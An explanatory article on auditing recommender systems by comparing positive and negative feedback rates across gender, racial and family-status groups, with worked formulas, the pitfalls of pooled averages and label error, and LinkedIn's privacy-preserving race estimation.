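# Auditing recommender systems by comparing user feedback rates across demographic groups

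## What is a feedback-rate audit, and what is it meant to find?

A feedback-rate audit is a check on a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts, songs, jobs or homes an online platform shows each user. The auditor divides users into groups, such as women and men, and counts how often each group reacts well or badly to its recommendations. When one group hides or dislikes its recommendations much more often than another, the recommender may be serving that group worse, and the platform has reason to investigate. Platforms already log these reactions because the recommender uses them, so counting them takes little work. Interpreting the counts is harder, because two groups can react differently to recommendations that suit them equally well.

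### How a recommender works

*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) describes a recommender system's basic task as predicting how relevant each item is to a user, ranking the items by that prediction and showing the top of the list. On a social feed, "relevant" mostly means likely to draw a reaction. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists predicted reactions that include clicking on an author's profile, starting a comment, turning on a video's sound and skipping the first post.

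X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually detailed example because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 version fills the "For You" timeline. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers, then removes those that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's base score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. After some adjustments, the system puts the ranked posts into the timeline along with advertisements.

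The weights have a large effect on a post's score. The platform sets them, so it decides which reactions count as success, and it can change them. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the weights in the 2023 version as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like. Ignoring other reactions, the score is 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.33, most of which comes from the reply, even though a reply is unlikely. In August 2026 X published new weights that lowered the reply to 5.0. With the other two weights held fixed, the same post would score 0.16.

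The system logs what the user does next, and engineers use the log to train the next version of the models. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, an interview study with 11 practitioners at seven large technology companies, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) warn that this feedback loop can amplify disparities. For example, a small group produces few reactions, so the models have little data about its members and give them bad recommendations. Some members then stop reacting or leave, and the next round of training has even less data about the group.

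### Impressions and reactions

The unit of counting is the impression, which is one recommended item shown once to one user. Someone who scrolls past ten posts generates ten impressions. *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) uses the word for one view of a whole page of search results, so figures from search and from feeds are not directly comparable.

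The positive feedback rate is the share of impressions that lead to a favourable reaction, such as a like, a save, a job application or a long view. The negative feedback rate is the share that lead to an unfavourable reaction, such as a dislike, a hide, a report or a click on "not interested". Most impressions on a busy feed lead to neither, so the two rates do not add up to 100%, and a group can have high rates of both.

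Users give explicit feedback on purpose, while platforms infer implicit feedback from behaviour such as clicks or viewing time. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (2023) gives the example of a music service, where marking a track as a favourite is explicit feedback and playing it many times is implicit. Negative feedback can also be explicit, such as asking not to see a video again, or implicit, such as scrolling past it quickly. Yan and colleagues note that people give explicit feedback less consistently, but that implicit feedback is harder to interpret.

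Some platforms use negative feedback to rank posts. Meta says that when an Instagram user selects "Not interested", the system stops showing posts from that author and tries to demote similar content. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of a post and of others like it. The trade news site PPC Land reported that the code X released in January 2026 predicts blocks, mutes, reports and "not interested" clicks alongside likes and replies. An auditor inside such a company can therefore use the several measures of displeasure that the ranking system already collects.

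### From a gap to an investigation

To run the audit, the platform gives each user a group label, which is a record or an estimate of the group they belong to. It then computes each group's feedback rates over the same period and in the same part of the product. The feedback gap is the difference between one group's rate and the comparison group's. If the gap passes a preset threshold, the platform raises an alert and somebody investigates.

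People generally react better to recommendations that suit them. If a recommender suited two groups equally well, and the groups otherwise used the product in the same way, their feedback rates would be about equal. If the rates differ, either the recommender suits one group worse or the groups differ in some other way. That other difference is a confounder if it also affects feedback, and it can create a gap or hide one. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of reading speed. If older people read more slowly, they will spend longer on each page whether or not they like it, and a measure based on viewing time will make them look more satisfied than they are.

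A gap in feedback rates between groups is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the service is failing one of them. Investigators may find that a model has too little data on one group, or that a category of item is missing for it. The platform can then try a mitigation, which is a change to the data, model, ranking or product that reduces the disparity. Investigators may instead find that the groups use the feedback buttons differently and the service is fine.

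### What an overall average conceals

Platforms constantly monitor feedback rates, but usually for all users together, so a small group has little effect on the overall rate. Suppose 5% of impressions on a rental site go to parents with children at home, and the positive reaction is saving a listing. The company tests a new ranking model.

| Users | Impressions | Saves per 100 impressions, old model | Saves per 100 impressions, new model |
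|---|---|---|---|
| Without children | 950,000 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Parents | 50,000 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

Under the old model, parents already save listings much less often than other users, but the overall rate of 9.8 hides this because it is close to the majority's 10.0. Parents save a third fewer listings under the new model, yet the overall rate rises, so a team that looks only at the bottom row will launch the new model and call it an improvement. The problem gets worse if parents give up on the site. If they all left under the old model, the overall rate would rise from 9.8 to 10.0.

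Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, argue that an average may match no individual's experience of a system. Almost any change helps some people and hurts others, and they want evaluators to report how the gains and losses are distributed across people.

Splitting by group once may not be enough either. Mehrotra and colleagues imagine a search engine that gets 80% of its traffic from people in their twenties and 10% from people over fifty. Older users search more for retirement planning, and if the engine ranks those results poorly, the overall average will hardly show it. Looking only at retirement searches helps less than one would expect, because some come from younger people starting their careers, whose satisfaction can mask the problems of people close to retirement. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang,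 Ma and colleagues, 2022) also points out that a system can look fair by gender and fair by race and still treat some combination of the two unfairly.

### Three different things to measure

"Auditing a recommender for fairness" can mean several things, partly because a recommender affects both the people who receive recommendations (the viewer side) and the people or sellers it recommends (the provider side). Wang and colleagues describe a recommender as allocating information to users and exposure to items. The same person can be on either side. For example, a job seeker is a viewer when a site suggests vacancies and a recommended item when a recruiter searches the site for candidates.

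Quality of service means how well the system works for the viewers who use it, as distinct from how it distributes scarce opportunities. Feedback rates provide evidence about quality of service and little else. They come from real people responding to what they saw, but a click or a hide is only indirect evidence of how well the item served them.

Prediction accuracy on stored data also usually concerns viewers, but it involves no live reactions. The researcher holds back part of a record of past ratings or clicks, has a model make recommendations from the rest, and checks how many of the held-back favourites appear near the top of the list. Doing this separately for women and men shows whether the model predicts one group's tastes better. A related condition, predictive parity, requires that the same predicted score correspond to the same real outcome rate in every group. For example, women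 and men should be equally likely to like posts to which the model gives a 10% chance of a like. Most research on fair recommendation uses stored data, according to Rampisela, who says the main weakness is that the records are incomplete, and an item the user never rated normally counts as irrelevant even if the user would have loved it. The practitioners Yan and colleagues interviewed also could not tell from past data how people would behave with a new system, and they kept finding biases after launch that their earlier tests had missed.

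Exposure concerns the provider side, so the auditor looks at who appears in the recommendations and how high they rank, regardless of what viewers do next. Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited exposure in LinkedIn's Talent Search, which ranks candidates for recruiters. They collected the results for a range of occupations and compared the positions of people of different genders and races. A feedback-rate audit of the same product would split the recruiters into groups and count their reactions. It could find equal rates across those groups even if the ranking put qualified women on the fifth page.

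### Inside and outside the platform

In an internal audit, the company reviews its own service using its own records, which include impressions, reactions and at least some group labels. Mehrotra and colleagues worked this way, with proprietary data from Bing. An external auditor works without the company's cooperation and, by Mehrotra and colleagues' definition, relies only on publicly available information. Such an auditor normally has no group labels and no log of who saw what or how they reacted. Behzad and colleagues, working from outside LinkedIn, had to infer the gender and race of the people in the results.

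Outsiders audit recommender systems by creating artificial accounts, scraping pages or recruiting volunteers. Bekavac and Mayer observe that these auditors mostly infer how the system behaves from its outputs. The code X released shows which reactions its system predicts, but outsiders cannot use it to compute any group's feedback rate because it doesn't include users' actual reactions. The EU's Digital Services Act entitles vetted researchers to request non-public data to study systemic risks, which could in principle include logs of these reactions. For now, the feedback-rate audit is mainly a tool for insiders, and the public learns the results when a company publishes them.

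### Why gender, race and family status

A platform could group its users by any characteristic, but auditors usually start with protected attributes, which are characteristics for which the law restricts unequal treatment in some settings. Yan and colleagues note, for example, that racial discrimination is illegal in a recommender for jobs but not in one for dating. Employers, lenders and landlords have also long treated some groups defined by these attributes worse than others, and a model that learns from past behaviour can repeat that pattern.

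For gender, the documented harm concerns jobs. In an October 2026 interview published by Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, the lawyer Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann said that the Netherlands' human rights institute had found gender discrimination in the way Meta shows job advertisements to users. The case followed an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness, which paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral wording and pictures. Facebook still showed them selectively by gender. The case concerned advertising rather than an ordinary feed, but the same worry applies to any system that decides who sees a vacancy. User reactions may not reveal this harm, since a woman who never sees the advertisement cannot respond to it.

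Credit is the standard example of racial unfairness in recommender systems. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* calls a loan recommender fair if attributes such as an applicant's race do not influence approval. By extension, a loan marketplace would be unfair if it steered Black users towards more expensive loans than white users with the same credit record.

Family status, which here mainly means whether someone has children at home, matters most in housing. American estate agents have a history of steering minority buyers towards a few neighbourhoods. The US Fair Housing Act forbids this practice and also protects families with children. A rental site could unintentionally do something similar to parents by learning to show them only a narrow range of listings. Wang and colleagues name gender, age and race as the common ways to divide users in research on fair recommendation.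 Their examples don't include family status, and comparing feedback rates by it remains largely a proposal.

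## How are the rates calculated and compared?

A feedback rate is the number of reactions divided by the number of impressions. The auditor has to choose which reactions and impressions to count, what period to cover, and which comparison group to use. Each choice can change the size of the gap between groups, and some can reverse its direction, so the auditor should make these choices before looking at the results.

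### Choosing what to count

On a rental site, saving a listing or sending an enquiry is clearly favourable feedback, and hiding a listing is clearly unfavourable. A click is harder to classify, because someone may open a listing only to find that the flat is too small. One remedy is to define a favourable click more strictly. In their audit of Bing, Mehrotra and colleagues counted a click as successful only if the user stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. An impression that leads to both a save and an enquiry should count once, because the rate is a share of impressions.

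The reactions counted must also come from recommendations, because people find items in other ways too, such as search. *Yambda-5B* (2025), a dataset from the streaming service Yandex.Music, contains 2.27 billion recommended listens and 89.3 million likes, of which only 37.8 million came from recommendations. The correct like rate is therefore 1.7%. An auditor who divided all the likes by the recommended listens would get 3.9%, and would find a false gap between groups if one used search more.

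The denominator raises a similar problem, because a log may include items that the system sent to a phone but the user never scrolled down to. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited a news app whose log recorded the list prepared for each user each day but not which articles appeared on the screen. *Beyond Independent Predictions* (2026) separates the share of displayed items that users see from the click rate among the items they see. Multiplying the two gives the click rate among all displayed items. Suppose women see 80% of the items sent to them and men see 50%, and both save 5% of what they see. Their save rates are equal among items seen, but women save 4% of the items sent and men save 2.5%.

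Items seen are usually the better denominator, since nobody can react to a listing that never reached the screen. The other rate is still worth checking, because people may stop scrolling when the first few listings are bad.

Some auditors may prefer to count sessions or users, for example the share of users who hid anything in a month. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, and found that about 29% of users had flagged at least one video as unwanted. That share would grow over a longer period, and it would be higher in a group that watched more videos than another, even if both groups disliked the same proportion of them.

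The time window must be the same for every group. Mehrotra and colleagues used two weeks of searches, while Park used six months of news reading. A short window gives few reactions from a small group, but a long one may cover several versions of the recommender. People can also take days to react, particularly to something as expensive as a flat. The auditor should count reactions for the same number of days after each impression and leave out impressions too recent to have had that many days.

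Finally, the auditor needs a comparison group. With several racial groups, the auditor could compare each with the largest group, with everyone else or with the group that has the best rate. The last option is risky if the best rate belongs to a tiny group and is due to chance. Comparing a group with the overall average understates its gap with everyone else, because the average includes the group. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) divides the lowest rate among all the groups by the highest, which avoids the need to choose a comparison group.

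### The formulas and an example

The positive and negative rates have the same form, and the auditor can compare either one between groups as a difference or as a ratio:

- positive or negative feedback rate = impressions with that kind of reaction ÷ all the group's impressions
- feedback gap = the group's rate − the comparison group's rate
- ratio = the group's rate ÷ the comparison group's rate

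The following figures are invented. They describe a site that recommends rental listings, with households without children as the comparison group.

| | Without children | With children | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50,000 | 2,000 | | |
| Impressions | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | | |
| Saves or enquiries | 80,000 | 2,720 | | |
| Positive feedback rate | 8.0% | 6.8% | −1.2 points | 0.85 |
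| Hides | 10,000 | 600 | | |
| Negative feedback rate | 1.0% | 1.5% | +0.5 points | 1.5 |

If households with children had reacted at the same rates as other households, they would have saved or enquired about 3,200 listings instead of 2,720 and hidden 400 instead of 600. A later section covers the standard errors needed to judge whether chance could produce gaps this large.

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, gives the difference and the ratio as common measures of whether a model makes favourable decisions equally often for two groups. A feedback-rate audit applies the same measures to the users' decisions instead of the model's.

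### Weighting by impression or by user

The formulas above pool all of a group's impressions, so a household that saw 100 listings counts ten times as much as one that saw 10. The alternative is to calculate each user's own rate and then average those rates. If user *i* saw *nᵢ* items and reacted favourably to *xᵢ* of them, and the group has *N* users:

- impression-weighted rate = (*x₁* + … + *x_N*) ÷ (*n₁* + … + *n_N*)
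- user-weighted rate = (*x₁*/*n₁* + … + *x_N*/*n_N*) ÷ *N*

The user-weighted and impression-weighted rates can differ widely when heavy users have a better experience than light ones. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 households with children see 60 listings each and save or enquire about 10% of them, while the other 1,600 see 10 listings each and save or enquire about 2%. Together they produce the 2,720 favourable reactions in the table, and the impression-weighted rate is 6.8%. The user-weighted rate is 3.6%, because four households in five have a rate of 2%. If every household without children had a rate of 8%, the gap would be −4.4 points when weighted by user and −1.2 points when weighted by impression.

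Pooling all events and averaging each user's rate can lead to opposite conclusions. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (Nie, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) gives a simplified example in which two versions of a website have two users each. With the old version, one user responds 200 times out of 300 and the other 10 times out of 30. With the new version, the figures are 20 out of 24 and 100 out of 200. The old version looks better when the events are pooled (64% to 54%), but the new one looks better when the users' rates are averaged (67% to 50%). Nie and colleagues had also seen the two methods disagree in practice at eBay, where they worked.

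The user-weighted average has been called a fairness metric because it treats each user equally. It also limits the influence of bots and other extremely active accounts, which matters on large platforms, where activity is very uneven. In *VK-LSVD*, Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026) describe over 40 billion video views on the Russian social network VK and report that a small fraction of users accounts for most of the engagement. The weakness of user weighting is that someone who saw one listing and saved it has a rate of 100% and counts as much as someone with a long record. An auditor can also calculate an average that weights every interaction equally, since computing both takes little computation. If the two differ, the next step is to look at heavy and light users separately.

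An audit of a search engine can also give each query equal weight. Mehrotra and colleagues averaged the measurements for each query before averaging across queries, so that the most popular searches would not dominate.

### Why both rates are needed

The auditor has to measure both positive and negative rates, because a low positive rate does not imply a high negative one. In the rental example, if no household both saved and hid the same listing, 91.7% of impressions for households with children led to neither a favourable nor an unfavourable reaction. On VK, users liked about 2.9% of the videos they were shown and disliked about 0.03%. *CoNRec* (2026), which develops a model for predicting what shoppers dislike, notes that a missing positive reaction usually indicates neutrality.

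| Group's positive rate | Group's negative rate | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | The recommendations suit this group better. |
| Lower | Higher | The recommendations suit this group worse. |
| Higher | Higher | The group uses the buttons more, or its recommendations are a mixture of very good and very bad. |
| Lower | Lower | The group uses the buttons less, or finds the recommendations dull but inoffensive. |

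Households with children fall in the second row, which is the strongest warning of the four. A general reluctance to press buttons cannot alone explain this pattern, because it would lower both rates. An auditor who looked only at saves could not have ruled that explanation out.

### Difference or ratio

In the rental example, the gap in positive feedback is larger when measured as a difference, at 1.2 percentage points compared with 0.5 for negative feedback. The gap in negative feedback is larger when measured as a ratio, because households with children save or enquire about listings 15% less often than other households but hide them 50% more often.

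The difference between the rates shows how many impressions are affected, but it can make serious problems with rare reactions look small. If one group on VK disliked videos twice as often as everyone else, the difference would be only about 0.03 points, while the ratio would be 2, which is hard to overlook. But ratios are unstable when the counts are tiny, and the auditor cannot calculate one if the comparison group's rate is zero. Rampisela lists division by zero among the known defects of fairness measures for recommenders.

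Thresholds borrowed from other fields do not solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows a research convention for model predictions, such as who will pass a bar exam, that treats a difference below 0.1, or ten percentage points, as broadly acceptable. By that standard, it would be acceptable for one group to hide 9% of its listings while everyone else hid 1%. The four-fifths rule, from US employment guidelines, requires the lower rate to be more than 80% of the higher one. In the rental example, the positive rates pass with a ratio of 85%, but the hide rates fail with a ratio of 67%.

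Yet the hide rates would pass easily if the auditor counted the listings that households did *not* hide, since 98.5% is almost the same as 99%. *Race and Mortality Revisited*, an article on health statistics, describes a related problem. As an outcome becomes more or less common, the relative gaps in the good outcome and the bad one tend to move in opposite directions. The absolute difference between the hide rates is half a percentage point either way.

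A gap can also grow when measured as a difference but shrink when measured as a ratio. Suppose the rental site makes its hide button larger, and the hide rates rise from 1.0% and 1.5% to 4.0% and 5.0%. The difference doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 points, while the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, warn that this can happen whenever both groups' rates rise or fall together. The simplest protection is to publish both measures beside the underlying rates. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, report that this is uncommon in health research.

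### Equality or a minimum

A platform also has to decide what results it would accept. It could require equality, meaning that every group's rates are about the same, or it could set a minimum standard for every group, such as a positive rate of at least 6% and a negative rate of no more than 2%. Households with children would meet that minimum standard despite the gaps between their rates and those of other groups, but they would fail if the platform required a positive rate of 7%.

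Each standard allows a bad outcome. The rental site could equalize save rates by making its recommendations worse for households without children until their rate also fell to 6.8%. Under a minimum of 6%, it could leave households with children at 6.8% and keep improving the service for everyone else.

*Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) provides a real case in which the standards conflict. The researchers had language models recommend musicians to about 16,600 listeners, divided into 29 groups by gender, age and continent, and used stored listening records to score the recommendations from 0 to 1. When the prompts included the listeners' demographic details, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.33 for the model Qwen2.5 and 0.60 for GLM-4. Qwen2.5 does better by the equality standard, but its worst-served quarter of groups averaged only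 0.04, against 0.27 for GLM-4, and its average score across all listeners was less than half as high. Its gap was smaller largely because it served all the groups badly. The exact gaps may be unreliable, since the smallest group contained a single listener.

When a platform can improve a service for one group without making it worse for another, a minimum seems the more sensible requirement, and the gap is a reason to ask why one group does worse. Both standards rely on group averages. Rampisela and colleagues found that recommendations could be very fair between groups but very unfair between individuals, because quality varied so much within each group.

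### How well reactions measure satisfaction

Users rarely give negative feedback. VK's users liked videos about 99 times as often as they disliked them. Yandex.Music's users were more willing to use dislikes, but they still disliked only about 0.25% of recommended listens. Among the minority of Kuaishou users who flagged any video in a month, 96% flagged fewer than one video in 100, and 60% flagged fewer than one in 1,000.

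Negative feedback is scarce partly because of how the controls are designed. De Toni and colleagues note that flagging a video on Kuaishou takes several steps, so many people probably skip it. In *USM* (2024), Yu, Wen and colleagues, who worked at TikTok, attribute the scarcity to the limited visibility of the options. The measured rate also depends on which controls an audit counts. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants said they had marked posts as "not interested", while fewer had blocked or reported anything. An audit that counted only reports would miss most of the displeasure users express.

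Skips are far more common but more ambiguous. Viewing time is also ambiguous. De Toni and colleagues found that flagged and unflagged videos had the same distribution of viewing times, so a long view does not show that the viewer welcomed the video.

Platforms can test these signals by asking users directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou asked some viewers whether they were satisfied with the current video. Viewers behaved more favourably than their own average towards videos they called satisfying, and less favourably towards those they called unsatisfying. This is some evidence that the signals reflect satisfaction, but the question appeared only after someone had watched at least seven seconds or half the video, so the test doesn't cover videos that people skipped at once.

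The match is much looser for individual recommendations. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares the company's earlier rules for inferring interest with users' survey answers. When the rules indicated that a video matched a user's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. The rules also identified only 45.4% of the videos that users considered a match. A model trained on survey answers raised those figures to 63.2% and 66.1%.

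*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), another study from Meta, asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Their answers shared little information with any single engagement signal. However, intending to return is not quite the same as being satisfied, and a reaction as rare as a like provides limited information about the many impressions without one. When the team used predicted answers to adjust the ranking, likes rose while skips, reports and "not interested" clicks fell. Feedback rates therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to changes across millions of impressions, even though a single reaction is a poor guide to what one person thought. These results pool all users, so they don't show whether a hide means the same thing in each group, which an audit also needs to know.

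A survey could provide a second measure for each group, but people who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them. Yu and colleagues correct for this by estimating each user's chance of responding and giving more weight to answers from people less likely to respond. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts twice as much as one from someone with a 2% chance. But weighting cannot replace missing answers. Kuaishou showed its survey question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those drew a response. At those rates, the 40,000 impressions for households with children in the rental example would yield fewer than four answers.

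## Where do the group labels come from, and how may they be used?

The calculations so far assumed that the rental site knew which households had children. In practice, platforms rarely have a reliable group label for every user, and they often have none for race or family status. They have to ask users, use existing account data, or estimate the labels.

| Source of the label | How the platform gets it | Who is missing or mislabelled |
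|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Users answer an optional survey | People who decline, or whose identity is not among the options |
| Account data | Users fill in a field when they sign up | People who skipped the field, answered falsely or have changed since |
| Names and places | The platform applies census statistics to a surname and postcode | People whose name or neighbourhood is unusual for their group |
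| Perceived identity | Someone judges from a name or photo how others would see the user | Users without photos, and those whom others see differently from how they see themselves |
| Behaviour | A model guesses from memberships, purchases or clicks | People who behave unlike the rest of their group |

Self-report is the best evidence of how people identify, but most people don't answer. LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey called Self-ID, and by 2023 more than 10 million members had shared some aspect of their identity (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*). But the company knows the race of only about 6% of its US members (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). Those who answered also differ systematically from those who did not, so LinkedIn tried to correct for this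 by modelling who responds. The corrected results showed the right direction of bias but didn't reliably measure its size, and engineers would have had to redo the correction for every system they tested.

Perceived identity is better suited to auditing how people treat one another. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse compares how often hosts accept bookings from guests of different perceived races. A host who discriminates is reacting to a guest's name and photo, so perceived race is the relevant label. On most feeds, nobody looks at the viewer before choosing what to recommend, so perceived identity is a weaker choice for a feedback-rate audit.

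LinkedIn also considered estimating race from the affiliations members had expressed on the site. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that LinkedIn rejected the idea because it did not want to assign a race to anyone and because affiliations are unreliable evidence of race.

### Gender

Gender is the easiest of the three attributes to label, since many platforms ask for it. LinkedIn had asked members worldwide for years before it launched Self-ID in 2021. The usual weakness is in the categories. When Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues published the gender balance of one LinkedIn product, they rescaled the figures to men and women only, leaving out non-binary members and those whose gender was undisclosed or unknown. An audit with only two categories, including one that guesses gender from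 first names, cannot detect poor service to non-binary users.

There may be too few non-binary users for a precise rate, but the auditor can still report how many people the comparison omits. Calculating feedback rates for users without a gender label is also worthwhile, because the log contains their reactions too. For example, people who declined to give their gender might hide twice as many recommendations as those who gave it, and a comparison of labelled women and men would miss that difference.

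### Race

American companies that lack self-reports often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two sets of US census figures: the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and the share of each racial group that lives in a given postal area. For each race, the method multiplies

- the probability of that race given the surname × the probability of living in that area given the race

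and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and a postal area contains 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. The products are 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, so someone with that surname in that area has an 82% chance of being Black.

The calculation assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group. As a counterexample, Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that Asian Americans named Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. The method also works less well for younger people, and its six categories fit some users badly. People of Middle Eastern descent had no category of their own until the US government revised its standard in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt the revision.

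LinkedIn keeps the probabilities instead of giving each member the most likely label, which would introduce more error. Every user then counts partly towards each group:

- a group's feedback rate = the sum of (probability × reactions) ÷ the sum of (probability × impressions)

If the person in the example saw 100 listings and hid two, they would add 82 impressions and 1.64 hides to the Black total, and 18 impressions and 0.36 hides to the white total. Osoba and colleagues warn that people whose name and location give little indication of their race count almost equally towards every group, which pulls the measured gap towards zero.

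The method depends on US census tables and categories. In Europe, where Roma descent, religion or migration status may matter more than the categories on a US form, a platform would need different data and would first have to decide which groups to compare. Outside auditors have even fewer options. Some have used US voter registration lists, which include demographic details. Behzad and colleagues inferred labels for LinkedIn candidates and acknowledge that these labels are noisy.

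### Family status

The systems that LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta use to measure disparities by race offer little help with family status. Platforms seldom record it, and it changes when, for example, a couple has a baby, a teenager turns 18, or a parent gains shared custody. The auditor therefore needs dated labels to match each impression with the user's family status at that time. If the site relies on what people said when they joined, many new parents will be counted in the comparison group.

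How a group is defined also matters. In US housing law, familial status means having a child under 18 in the household, and the protection also covers pregnant people. A label for anyone who has ever had children would wrongly include retired couples whose children have left home.

A rental site could ask users whether children will live with them, but some parents will refuse in case a landlord sees the answer. The site could instead guess from searches for three-bedroom flats near schools. That would mislabel some housemates as parents and miss parents who can afford only one bedroom, who may be the ones the site serves worst. It seems better to ask a separate, optional question and promise not to show landlords the answer, even if few people reply.

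### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a site compares households with children (group A) and without (group B), whose true feedback rates are *r_A* and *r_B*. Let *a* be the share of impressions labelled A that really belong to A, and *b* the equivalent share for B. If the errors are unrelated to feedback within each true group, each measured rate is a mixture of the two true rates:

- measured rate for label A = *a* × *r_A* + (1 − *a*) × *r_B*
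- measured rate for label B = *b* × *r_B* + (1 − *b*) × *r_A*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

- measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*r_A* − *r_B*)

In the earlier rental example, households with children hid 1.5% of listings and other households hid 1.0%, a true gap of 0.5 points. If 70% of the impressions labelled "with children" and 99% of those labelled "without children" are correct, the measured rates are 1.35% and 1.005%. The measured gap is about 0.35 points, which is 0.69 times the true gap, and the ratio of the two rates falls from 1.5 to 1.34. With worse labels, the gap disappears if the two percentages of correct labels add up to 100%, and it reverses if they add up to less.

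The formula uses the share of *labels* that are correct. Vendors and researchers often quote the share of *people* the method labels correctly, which for a small group greatly overstates how accurate the labels are. The rental site has 2,000 households with children and 50,000 without. A method that labels 95% of each kind correctly will find 1,900 of the households with children but also mislabel 2,500 of the others, so only 43% of the households labelled as having children actually have them. Almost all the "without children" labels are right, so the measured gap is about 0.43 times the true one, or 0.21 points instead of 0.5.

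An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can divide the measured gap by (*a* + *b* − 1) to estimate the true one. This magnifies chance variation by the same factor, so the corrected figure is less precise than it looks. To estimate *a* and *b*, the auditor needs a set of users whose true group is known. If that set consists of survey volunteers, the labels may be more accurate for them than for other users.

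### When errors depend on behaviour

This arithmetic assumes that mislabelled people react the same way as correctly labelled people in the same true group. That assumption is especially likely to fail when labels are inferred from behaviour, because the audit also measures behaviour.

Suppose the rental site labels a household as having children once the household has saved several family homes. Half of the 2,000 households with children get the label. The recommender serves them well, so they save 10% of the listings they see. The other half rarely see a suitable home, so they save only 3.6% and never get the label. Overall, households with children save 6.8% of listings, against 8.0% for other households. But the audit would report 10% for households with children and 7.9% for everyone else, turning a true gap of −1.2 points into one of +2.1. Because every "with children" label is correct,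 and so are 98% of the other labels, the formula would have predicted almost no distortion.

Estimating race from names and places can cause a similar problem on a housing site. A Black renter in a mostly white area gets a low estimated probability of being Black. If mostly white areas have more listings, the renters who count most towards the Black total will be those with the fewest listings to choose from. The audit will then overstate the racial gap, because it counts part of the difference between neighbourhoods as a difference between races.

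The best protection is to use labels from outside the audited product and to repeat the comparison among users who have reported their group. If self-reported and estimated labels give opposite results, the auditor should trust neither until someone has explained the difference.

### Measuring without exposing individuals

A product team needs each group's feedback rates, but it does not need to know any user's race or gender. In LinkedIn's 2023 design, which Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe, a central system measures fairness, and the team that owns the recommender receives the results without access to the labels.

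A platform can also protect the labels by changing some of them at random. In LinkedIn's later system, a member's self-reported race has a 94.74% chance of staying the same and a 5.26% chance of becoming one of the other five categories, so anyone who sees a record cannot be sure it is true. These changes are unrelated to feedback, so the error formula applies. Flipping 5% of the rental site's labels would have the same effect as the 95%-accurate method above, but the site would know the flip rate and could divide by 0.43 to undo the shrinkage. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept such noise for measurement but not for mitigation, where a false label would mean knowingly giving an individual the wrong score.

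The later system, called Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation, is now in routine use at LinkedIn. It divides the work between two teams so that neither can connect a named member with both a race estimate and a test result:

1. The responsible AI team estimates each member's race probabilities, encrypts them along with the member IDs, and deletes the originals.
2. The product team encrypts its own list of member IDs and the values it wants to compare.
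3. Each team encrypts the other's IDs a second time. The order of encryption makes no difference, so the same member has the same code in both lists. The system can match the lists without revealing anyone's identity, and it then deletes the codes.
4. The responsible AI team multiplies the encrypted values by the race probabilities and adds up the results. The type of encryption allows this arithmetic on values the team cannot read.
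5. The product team decrypts only the results for each group.

Encrypted values of this type can be added but not divided, so the system totals each fraction's numerator and denominator separately and divides after decryption. The same procedure should work for a feedback rate, which is also one total divided by another. LinkedIn's published test of viewers compared ranking quality rather than feedback rates, and found no statistically significant differences among six racial groups on a system that recommends items to members.

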